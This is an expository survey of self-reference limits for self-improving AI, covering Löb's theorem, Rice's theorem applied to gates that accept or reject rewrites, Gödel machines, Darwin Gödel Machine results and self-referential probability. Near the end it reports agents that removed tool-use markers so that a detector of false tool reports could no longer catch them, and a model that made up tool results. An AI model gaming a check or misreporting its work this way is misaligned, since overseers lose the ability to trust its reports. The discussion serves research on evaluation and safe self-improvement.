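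Deleting the word "provable" wherever it occurs can turn a theorem into a false statement. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then $0 = 1$ is provable. Without "provable", this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then $0 = 1$", which is false.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to sentences that someone has a perfect justification for asserting. "$A$ is assertible" is written $\text{As}(A)$. The axioms let $\text{As}$ distribute over "and", "or" and "for every", and include the rule that $A$ implies $\text{As}(A)$. They leave out the converse, that $\text{As}(A)$ implies $A$. Weaver regards the converse as circular, because assuming it would mean assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use it.

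Given a theory $S$ that extends Peano arithmetic, Weaver adds these axioms and another stating that the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its one rule of inference preserves assertibility. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It already proves "for every $g$, $C(g)$ is provable", so every $C(g)$ is assertible, and therefore "for every $g$, $C(g)$" is assertible.

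If the machine may act on $\text{As}(A)$, the problem with "$A$ or $\Box A$" disappears as well, because each half implies $\text{As}(A)$.

One restriction in Weaver's system is that it uses intuitionistic logic, in which one may not simply assume "$A$ or not $A$". This principle still holds for Peano arithmetic's sentences about numbers, but it cannot be assumed for sentences that contain $\text{As}$. The reason is a sentence $Z$ that is equivalent to "$Z$ is not assertible". If $Z$ held, it would be assertible by the rule from $A$ to $\text{As}(A)$, and also not assertible, so $Z$ is false. A step from $\text{As}(Z)$ to $Z$ would then lead to a contradiction: since $Z$ is false, it would not be assertible, which is equivalent to $Z$, so $Z$ would also be true. Weaver's system does not have that step, but assuming that $Z$ is either assertible or not assertible would still make $0 = 1$ assertible.

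The other part is that the machine never gets from "assertible" to "true". Weaver proves that if the axioms of $S$ are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. This is a good reason to let the machine act on assertible sentences, but it is the designer's reason, and it depends on believing that $S$ is sound. If the assistant may also act on assertible sentences, the machine learns only that it is assertible that $A$ is assertible, and the system has no general rule for removing one "assertible". Weaver's proof does cover sentences in which the word is repeated any number of times.

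### Giving up one of the conditions

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies the derivation to logics of knowledge and belief, in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Many standard versions of these logics satisfy all three derivability conditions. Condition 3 is then positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. An agent that meets all three conditions and can consider self-referential sentences is subject to Löb's theorem.

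This leads to a contradiction in the standard logic of belief, which has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom by condition 1, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction, contrary to the axiom. Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection. One of his two logics instead requires that if an agent believes a statement, it does not believe that it doesn't know the statement. The other requires only that the agent does not *know* that it doesn't know the statement. In both, an agent can believe that it will rain without believing that it believes this.

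Dropping positive introspection blocks line 5 of the derivation for belief, but it does not prevent a contradiction for knowledge. Both logics keep condition 1 and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Let $N$ be equivalent to "the agent does not know $N$". If the agent knew $N$, then $N$ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know $N$, which proves $N$, and by condition 1 the agent knows $N$. Philosophers call this contradiction the knower paradox, and its derivation never uses positive introspection.

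Designers of a system that acts on proofs cannot make Ahrenbach's choice, because condition 3 is a theorem about ordinary provability. They could only replace "provable" with another formula. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser devised one that means "$A$ has a proof, and no smaller number codes a proof of not-$A$". $T$ can prove that $0 = 1$ is not provable in this sense. It has a proof of $0 \neq 1$, so it only has to check that none of the finitely many numbers below that proof's code is the code of a proof of $0 = 1$. The result therefore does not rule out a longer proof of $0 = 1$.

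The logician Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead. He constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They have subtraction and division as basic operations, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Under the coding used earlier, even the short formula $0 = 0$ has the number 2430, and a longer formula's number is a product of many more factors. A theory that cannot prove that such products exist cannot carry out the diagonal argument about its own proofs. This severely limits an agent that has to plan, because Willard's theories cannot prove that a program always stops if its running time grows quickly with its input. The theories can, however, take on many true sentences of arithmetic as extra axioms and remain consistent.

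Sergei Artemov keeps Peano arithmetic but questions whether a single sentence is the right way to express its consistency. He reads consistency as a scheme with one sentence, Weaver's $C(g)$, for each number $g$. Peano arithmetic proves every sentence in the scheme, and also proves that a certain mechanical procedure finds all of these proofs. In this sense it proves its own consistency. This is important for understanding what Gödel's theorem means for the foundations of mathematics, but it does not help the agent with its successor. The agent can confirm that any given list of formulas is not a proof of $0 = 1$, but it still cannot combine these cases into one premise. Even the consistency of $T$ would not guarantee that every action $T$ proves safe is safe.

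### Estimates that remain open to revision

A reasoner that does not demand proof may avoid the derivation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a formal account of arguments that support a best guess but can later turn out to be misleading. Their main example is the twin prime conjecture. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. Without a reason to think that "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" are related, one can treat them as independent, which gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ twin prime pairs up to $N$, and infinitely many overall.

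The same argument would predict infinitely many pairs of primes of the form $x$ and $x + 1$. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Adding this fact overturns the estimate. Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator* as a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability, which may change when someone adds an argument.

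Löb's theorem does not apply directly to such a program. Suppose it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability of at least 90%. It might give exactly 90% to $A$ and to "if $A$ then $B$", but only 80% to $B$. It would then accept the first two but not $B$, which violates condition 2. This violation disappears at a threshold of 100%, so the program can avoid the theorem only by accepting statements that are less than certain.

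An estimator that escapes the derivation may still give unreliable estimates. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has all six. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They add that Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, and sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

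### Proofs that make themselves true

Löb's theorem can also help a system reach a conclusion about itself. If a program is built so that a proof of $\varphi$ would cause $\varphi$ to be true, then $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ from the program's definition, and by the theorem $T$ also proves $\varphi$. Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so in 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

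Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove this version for a specific theory, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols", and let $\varphi(k)$ be a claim that depends on $k$. If the theory proves that

$$\Box_k\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ above some number},$$

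then for all large enough $k$ it proves $\varphi(k)$ in at most $k$ symbols. Condition 3 needs a counterpart with a limit too, because a proof that a proof exists could be much longer than the proof itself. Critch had assumed that its length grows only in proportion. Duclaux and colleagues show that a polynomial limit is enough, and they prove that their theory meets it.

They apply the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. The players are programs that can read each other's source code.

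A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own, so a single extra space prevents cooperation. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of up to $k$ symbols for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since the theory is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

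Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their limit $k$ on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does. Let $\varphi(k)$ be "DupocBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy". If $\varphi(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, so $\varphi(k)$ is true. The theory can prove this implication, so by the theorem, $\varphi(k)$ has such a proof for every large enough $k$, and both copies find it and cooperate. The argument shows that a large enough $k$ exists but does not compute one, and Duclaux and colleagues consider the proof search impractical to run.

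The theorem leads to whichever action a proof would trigger, good or bad. CupodBot has the opposite rule to DupocBot and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect, even though its rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. Another program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell stated in 2022 that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large $k$ it defects against every program. If DIMCID found the proof it looks for, it would defect, so "DIMCID cooperates" would be false, and a conditional with a false first part is true whatever the other program does.

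Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of the 159,000 lines of formal proof behind these results. A small program at the core of the proof assistant Lean checked every step, so they did not rely on the agents' accuracy. Weaver's machine similarly has to check its assistant's proofs.

Proving that a limited proof search fails can be harder than proving that it succeeds, because a successful search produces a proof. For example, a contrarian program can use a proof search as its predictor. It searches all proofs of up to $k$ symbols for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of at most $k$ symbols establishes that it defects. The theory can establish this with a longer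 proof that checks all the shorter ones, since there are finitely many.

The same holds for a limited form of consistency. For each $n$, the theory proves that no proof of up to $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that the length of the theory's proof of this must grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of $n$. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

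## Deciding automatically whether a change to a program improves it

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. The rule could use tests, statistics or the output of another program instead of proofs. In their model, Moser and colleagues call this rule the gate and require it to be total. The limits on gates are closely related to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

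### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns the functions that programs compute, regardless of the programs' text or speed. A property of programs is *extensional* if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Outputs 26 on input 0" is extensional, but "is 200 characters long" is not, because adding a comment changes a program's length without changing the function it computes. "Stops within 1,000 steps" is not extensional either, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. By the theorem, no total procedure can decide an extensional property for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do.

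The proof uses a program similar to the contrarian program. Suppose a total procedure D decides the property, and let $a$ be a program that has it and $b$ one that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, some program runs D on its own text, then behaves like $b$ if D returns yes and like $a$ if D returns no. Since the property depends only on the function a program computes, this program lacks the property if D returns yes and has it if D returns no, which contradicts the assumption that D decides the property.

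This applies to self-improvement when the property is "scores higher than the current program $p$". If the score depends only on what a program computes, and some but not all programs score higher than $p$, then no algorithm can decide for every candidate whether it scores higher than $p$.

### A candidate that is better only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A gate $V$ receives the current program $p$ and a candidate $q$. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only candidates that score higher than $p$, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. No total gate is both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

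For the proof, let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. The candidate $q$ obtains its own text and runs V on $p$ and $q$. It outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. If V accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and does not improve on $p$, so V is not sound. If V rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and improves on $p$, so V is not complete.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

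Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They regard this candidate as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, where a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task. The resemblance is loose, because a program that games a test usually does well on the test and badly elsewhere, and it does not need to run the test on itself.

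A searcher's task seems easier than a gate's. It only has to return one improvement whenever a proposal generator offers any, and it may read the generator's code. Theorem 2 shows that no total searcher can do this for every generator. In the counterexample, the generator's first proposal, $q$, runs the searcher on that same generator, and $q$ outputs 0 if the searcher picks $q$ and 1 otherwise. All other proposals are $p$ itself. If the searcher picks $q$, then $q$ is not an improvement. If it does anything else, $q$ is the only improvement and the searcher misses it.

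Random choice does not help. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and, for each candidate, gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. Because it always stops, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for a given candidate. A program that tosses no coins can try them all, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept if that chance is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

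Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. The protection also weakens over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from past verdicts. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, because they do not count a person as a total computable procedure. The theorem therefore does not apply to human reviewers, but this is not evidence that they judge well.

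### What a time limit restores

Rice's theorem does not cover scores with a time limit, because these depend on a program's speed as well as the function it computes. For example, suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. Running the program for $T$ steps determines its score.

Moser and colleagues add two limits, one on the number of proposals and one on the time for generating each. Their tester first scores the current program. It then generates and scores the proposals one by one, skips any that take too long to generate, and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. The tester always stops, and anything it returns is an improvement by the time-limited score. If the generator produces every proposal in time and at least one scores higher than the current program, the tester finds an improvement. The limits may vary with the programs,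 as long as the tester can compute them in advance.

The self-referential candidate no longer makes the tester give a wrong answer. As with the predictor that stops after a million steps, a candidate that runs the tester on itself cannot finish within the tester's limit of $T$ steps. Its time-limited score is therefore 0, so rejecting it is correct.

The same candidate may well be an improvement by the original score, because it outputs 1 after its copy of the tester rejects it. The tester is correct about the time-limited score but misses an improvement that takes more than $T$ steps to appear.

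Scores that depend on interaction with an environment require further restrictions. Moser and colleagues assume finitely many actions and observations, exact fractions for all probabilities and rewards, a fixed number of interactions, and a limit on computing time per interaction. These assumptions make exhaustive testing possible in principle, but with ten possible observations at each of 20 interactions, there can be $10^{20}$ histories to evaluate.

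### Five accepted changes that halve the true score

Even if the tester is right about every change, a series of accepted changes can make a program worse. Moser and colleagues show this with two scores. The measured score counts the tasks a program solves within $T$ steps, and the true score counts all the tasks it solves.

Take ten tasks and a program that solves all of them, but needs more than $T$ steps for each. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each change makes the program solve one of the late tasks in time and fail another one completely:

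| Changes accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The tester accepts every change because the measured score rises each time. Nobody has designed a candidate to defeat the tester, and none of the programs refers to itself.

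Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. This would reveal the loss only if earlier versions were kept for comparison, because the final program solves five tasks under either limit.

Whether the program has become worse depends on the purpose of the time limit. If its users never wait longer than $T$ steps, late answers are worthless to them and every change was an improvement. The example shows a risk when the limit exists only to keep tests short and users would willingly wait longer.

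### Accepting only proven improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, what the designers know about the environment, the machine's own initial program, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The program can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

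The proof searcher generates replacement code and candidate proofs in pairs until one proves that running the replacement now has higher expected utility than continuing with the current program. The machine then runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Continuing with the current program includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better replacement. Schmidhuber concludes that any accepted change is "globally optimal", but only in this sense, and only given the machine's axioms and initial search method. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements, so in general the guarantee requires true axioms. The Löbian obstacle can also arise if the replacement will itself act on proofs from the same axioms.

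Moser and colleagues point out that a gate that accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. Suppose it missed only finitely many under their simple score. A program could then list every improvement by going through all proofs and adding the missing cases. Let $q$ be a program that outputs 1 immediately, so that $q$ improves on a program $p$ exactly when $p$ does not output 1. One could then decide whether $p$ outputs 1 by running $p$ while watching the list, because eventually either $p$ would output 1 or the list would include $q$ as an improvement on $p$. Rice's theorem rules out deciding this extensional property.

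With this score, an improvement is missed only when the axioms cannot prove that the current program fails. If running the current program shows that it outputs 0, a record of a better candidate's run is enough to prove the improvement. With a more demanding score, such as whether a program is right on every input, the axioms may also be unable to prove that the candidate succeeds.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, but considers Rice's theorem largely irrelevant in practice because a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also need not calculate exact utilities. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the small effort of the change, whatever the exact benefit. Schmidhuber adds that if a change has no proof of usefulness, humans cannot do much either. This last point is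 less convincing, since engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested but not proved useful.

Finding the proofs is also extremely slow at first. The initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time according to its prior probability. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of $50^{-20}$. The search may then take about $10^{34}$ times as long as running that program directly. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but only after the initial searcher has found a proof that the change is worthwhile.

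### Replacing proofs with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace proofs with coding tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may help in one setting and confuse the system in another. Their system consists of coding agents, Python programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. The agents rewrite these programs, but the language model stays the same.

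The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive that begins with one agent. In each round, it picks parents from the archive, and a separate language model reads each parent's test logs and suggests an improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Its score affects only its chance of becoming a parent, which is proportional to

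$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. Without children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine such children, the two are about equally likely to be picked.

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained a tool for replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

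Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested simpler versions, using a smaller set of Polyglot tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Initial agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These results suggest that keeping weaker agents helps. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a gate that accepted only higher scores would have rejected them. However, part of the advantage may come from spending more, since a run without the archive, or with the initial agent making every change, cost only about $10,000.

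A similar system from the same year, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always has the best agent so far make the next change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the agent's score on a set of 50 tasks rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds. Its selection rule is much the same as the one that performed worse in the table, but that rule was tested on different tasks.

Later systems choose or evaluate agents differently. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine considers both an agent's own performance and that of its descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that evolves together with the coding agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and that a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues scored 78.3%. The two systems use different language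 models, so the scores do not show which design is better. With only 60 tasks, the 56.7% score also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for suggesting improvements is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system rewrite this procedure too. The new system also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and the procedures it developed for those tasks helped it grade solutions to mathematics problems. In the main experiments, it could not change how it was evaluated or how it chose parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

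### What the tests cannot show

A high score on a few tasks can be partly luck, so a search that picks the highest of many such scores tends to pick one that is too high. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the initial agent scored about 14% on both.

Some of the improvement carries over when the agents use a different language model from the one used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5%. But when Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched the best Polyglot agent to the same model, it scored 36.8%, barely more than the initial agent's 35.6%.

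They also assume that an agent that does better on coding tests is better at improving itself. This is plausible because improving itself is also a coding task, and there is some evidence for it. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the initial agent made every change. But an agent that can edit code does not necessarily choose good changes.

In another experiment, the system found a way to raise its score without solving the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system evolve agents to prevent this, and scored each agent out of 2.0. The agent's code added special markers whenever it really used a tool, and they detected false reports by checking whether the model had copied these markers into its own text. One agent reached 1.67 with real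 countermeasures. After two changes, another reached 2.0 by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect false reports.

The agents had been instructed not to change the markers, and the detector's code was hidden from them. They cheated this way more often when they could see the code. Requiring a proof would not have solved the problem, because removing the markers would increase the utility of a Gödel machine that had this score as its utility function, and the machine could accept the change as soon as it proved this.

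## Self-models that hold probabilities

A limited proof search either finds a proof or does not. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts such searches with reasoning under logical uncertainty, in which a reasoner assigns something like a probability to a statement it has neither proved nor refuted. A self-model can also assign probabilities, for example by giving a particular next output a 70% chance instead of making a definite forecast. A contrarian program can still react to that number, but the resulting error is a matter of degree.

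### An event that depends on its own probability

Suppose a system has to assign a probability $p$ to an event that happens exactly when $p$ is below 0.5. A small change to the contrarian program produces such an event. The modified program runs the system's forecaster on the program's own text and prints 1 if the result is below 0.5. The squared error of a forecast is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

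| Forecast | Does the event happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.5625 |
| 0.49 | yes | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | no | 0.5625 |
| 1 | no | 1 |

If the forecast is below 0.5, the event happens and the error is more than 0.25. If the forecast is 0.5 or above, the event does not happen and the error is at least 0.25. The lowest possible error is therefore 0.25, which only a forecast of exactly 0.5 achieves. Someone who answers "50%" to every yes/no question without reading it gets the same error each time, so the system cannot do better on this event than a forecaster who knows nothing.

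Other thresholds allow smaller errors. If the event happens exactly when $p$ is below 0.8, a forecast of 0.79 makes it happen, with an error of 0.0441. As the forecast approaches 0.8 from below, the error approaches 0.04, but a forecast of exactly 0.8 gives an error of 0.64. For a threshold $t$, the error cannot go below the smaller of $t^2$ and $(1-t)^2$, and this limit is highest at $t = 0.5$.

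### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given probability $p$ happen about a fraction $p$ of the time. Suppose a system forecasts 1,000 events, each of which happens exactly when its forecast is below the threshold of 0.5. If the system alternates between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, every event forecast at 0.49 happens and none forecast at 0.51 does, so 500 happen in total. An auditor who rounds the forecasts to the nearest 10% puts all the events in the 50% group and concludes that the calibration is perfect, even though a forecast of "about 50%" doesn't help anyone bet on an individual event.

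An auditor who keeps the second decimal reaches the opposite conclusion, because the events forecast at 49% always happened and those forecast at 51% never did. Always forecasting exactly 50% would lower the squared error slightly, from 0.2601 to 0.25, but then none of the 1,000 events would happen, so the calibration would be poor at any level of rounding.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters who follow the laws of probability must be certain that their own forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run. Three years later, David Oakes showed that no deterministic rule for turning past results into forecasts is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. In a comment on Oakes's paper, Dawid gave an example in which each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so forecasts below 0.5 are always too low and the rest are always too high.

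Random forecasts can avoid this result. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra have the forecaster assign probabilities to several possible forecasts and draw one at random. Each event may depend on the past and on those probabilities, but not on the current draw. Under these conditions, their rule becomes as well calibrated as desired, with probability approaching 1, for any sequence of events.

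The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose an opponent has to fix the chance of each event and reveal it to the forecaster, who then announces the nearest permitted forecast. If the chance is 37% and the permitted forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, the forecaster announces 35%, and in the long run the forecasts are off by at most about five percentage points. The minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, guarantees that the forecaster can do equally well by committing to a strategy first, provided that the strategy may be random and the opponent does not see the draws in advance. In Hart's version, $N^3$ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to $1/N$, so an error of 10% takes at most 1,000 forecasts.

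The protection fails if the contrarian program receives the forecast the system actually drew, because Dawid's example then applies as before. Foster and Vohra's rule also works without any information about what produces the events, so good calibration alone is weak evidence that a system has an accurate self-model.

Sham Kakade and Foster showed in 2004 that a deterministic rule can meet a weaker standard of calibration for every sequence. Under this standard, the groups of forecasts have gradual boundaries, so a forecast of 0.499 counts partly towards the group below 0.5 and partly towards the group above it.

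### Caie and Campbell-Moore on breaking the laws of probability

Let A be the sentence "the system gives A a probability below 0.5". The laws of probability require the probabilities of A and not-A to sum to 1. The philosopher Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that a rational agent should violate this requirement. If the system gives 0.5 to both sentences, A is false and the squared errors add up to 0.5. If it gives 0.5 to A and 1 to not-A, A is still false but the total is only 0.25. No other pair has a total this low, since the squared error for A alone is at least 0.25.

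This conflicts with a well-known argument that following the laws of probability makes beliefs more accurate. Normally, someone who gives probability 0.5 to a sentence and 1 to its negation can reduce their total squared error by switching to 0.25 and 0.75. The total falls from 1.25 to 1.125 if the sentence is true, and from 0.25 to 0.125 if it is false. With A, however, the switch makes the sentence true, so the total rises from 0.25 to 1.125. The argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the facts stay the same when the beliefs change.

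Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that the problem lies in Caie's standard of accuracy and that the laws need not be given up. The standard does recommend odd beliefs. The system would be certain that A is false while giving A a probability of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the standard recommends no belief, because accuracy improves as the probability approaches 0.8 from below but drops sharply at 0.8 itself. Caie's calculation is correct, and an engineer whose only goal was a low squared error would have to consider it. It supports his conclusion about rational belief only if an agent should choose beliefs partly for their effect on the facts.

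Campbell-Moore's own theory, in *How to express self-referential probability*, allows a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It extends a method that Saul Kripke devised for truth. The method starts with sentences that do not mention probability, then settles statements about their probabilities, then statements about the probabilities of those statements, and so on. The method never settles A because A depends on its own probability. The theory therefore gives A only the full range from 0 to 1. This avoids a contradiction but is even less informative than a forecast of 50%.

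### Why certainty about one's own certainty fails

To model its own probabilities accurately, a system would need to know what they are. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that, under fairly weak assumptions about probability, a contradiction follows from requiring only that a system that is certain of a sentence also be certain that it is certain.

The proof adapts the knower paradox, using a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to "the system is not certain of $\lambda$". Unlike knowledge, certainty does not guarantee truth, so the proof relies on the new requirement instead. If the system were certain of $\lambda$, it would also be certain that it was certain of $\lambda$, and hence certain of not-$\lambda$, which is impossible. The contradiction then follows as it does for knowledge.

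Campbell-Moore restates principles of this kind with the word "true": if it is true that a sentence has a given probability, the agent is certain that this is true. In her theory, neither "A has a probability of at least 0.5" nor its denial counts as true, so the principle does not apply to A and no contradiction follows.

### Knowing a probability to within any margin

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, keeps single-number probabilities but lets the system know them less precisely. It grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his colleagues show that such a language can nevertheless contain a symbol for its own probabilities, a result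 that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presents as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let $P$ assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences that contain the symbol $P$. The draft calls $P$ *coherent* if it gives 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, and if

$$P(\varphi) = P(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) + P(\varphi \text{ and not } \psi)$$

for all sentences $\varphi$ and $\psi$. It also gives 1 to the axioms of the theory in use. The *reflection principle* requires that, for all fractions $a$ and $b$,

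$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1.$$

If the system gives rain a probability of 0.7, it gives probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and to the claim that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

The inequalities have to be strict. Take the sentence A, which states that $P(A)$ is below 0.5. If $P(A)$ were 0.3, the system would be certain that $P(A)$ lies between −1 and 0.5, so it would have to give A a probability of 1. If $P(A)$ were 0.7, the system would be certain that $P(A)$ is above 0.5 and would have to give A a probability of 0. The same reasoning rules out every other value except 0.5. Every interval with 0.5 strictly inside it includes values on both sides of 0.5, so at $P(A) = 0.5$ the system is certain that $P(A)$ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but not that it is below 0.5 or that it is at least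 0.5. If the principle allowed the endpoints, the system would be certain that $P(A)$ is at least 0.5 and would have to give A a probability of 0, which would rule out 0.5 as well.

The system assigns probability 1 to $P(A)$ lying within each such interval around 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to $P(A)$ being below 0.5. This is possible because the axioms do not rule out infinitesimals, which are nonzero numbers closer to zero than any ordinary fraction. Half of the system's probability goes to interpretations of the axioms in which $P(A)$ is below 0.5 by an infinitesimal amount.

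The draft proves that a suitable $P$ exists by assigning to each candidate $P$ the set of all coherent probabilities that are certain of $P$'s values in the sense of the principle. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some $P$ belongs to its own set. The proof does not show how to compute $P$, and the result alone does not give an agent a way around the Löbian obstacle.

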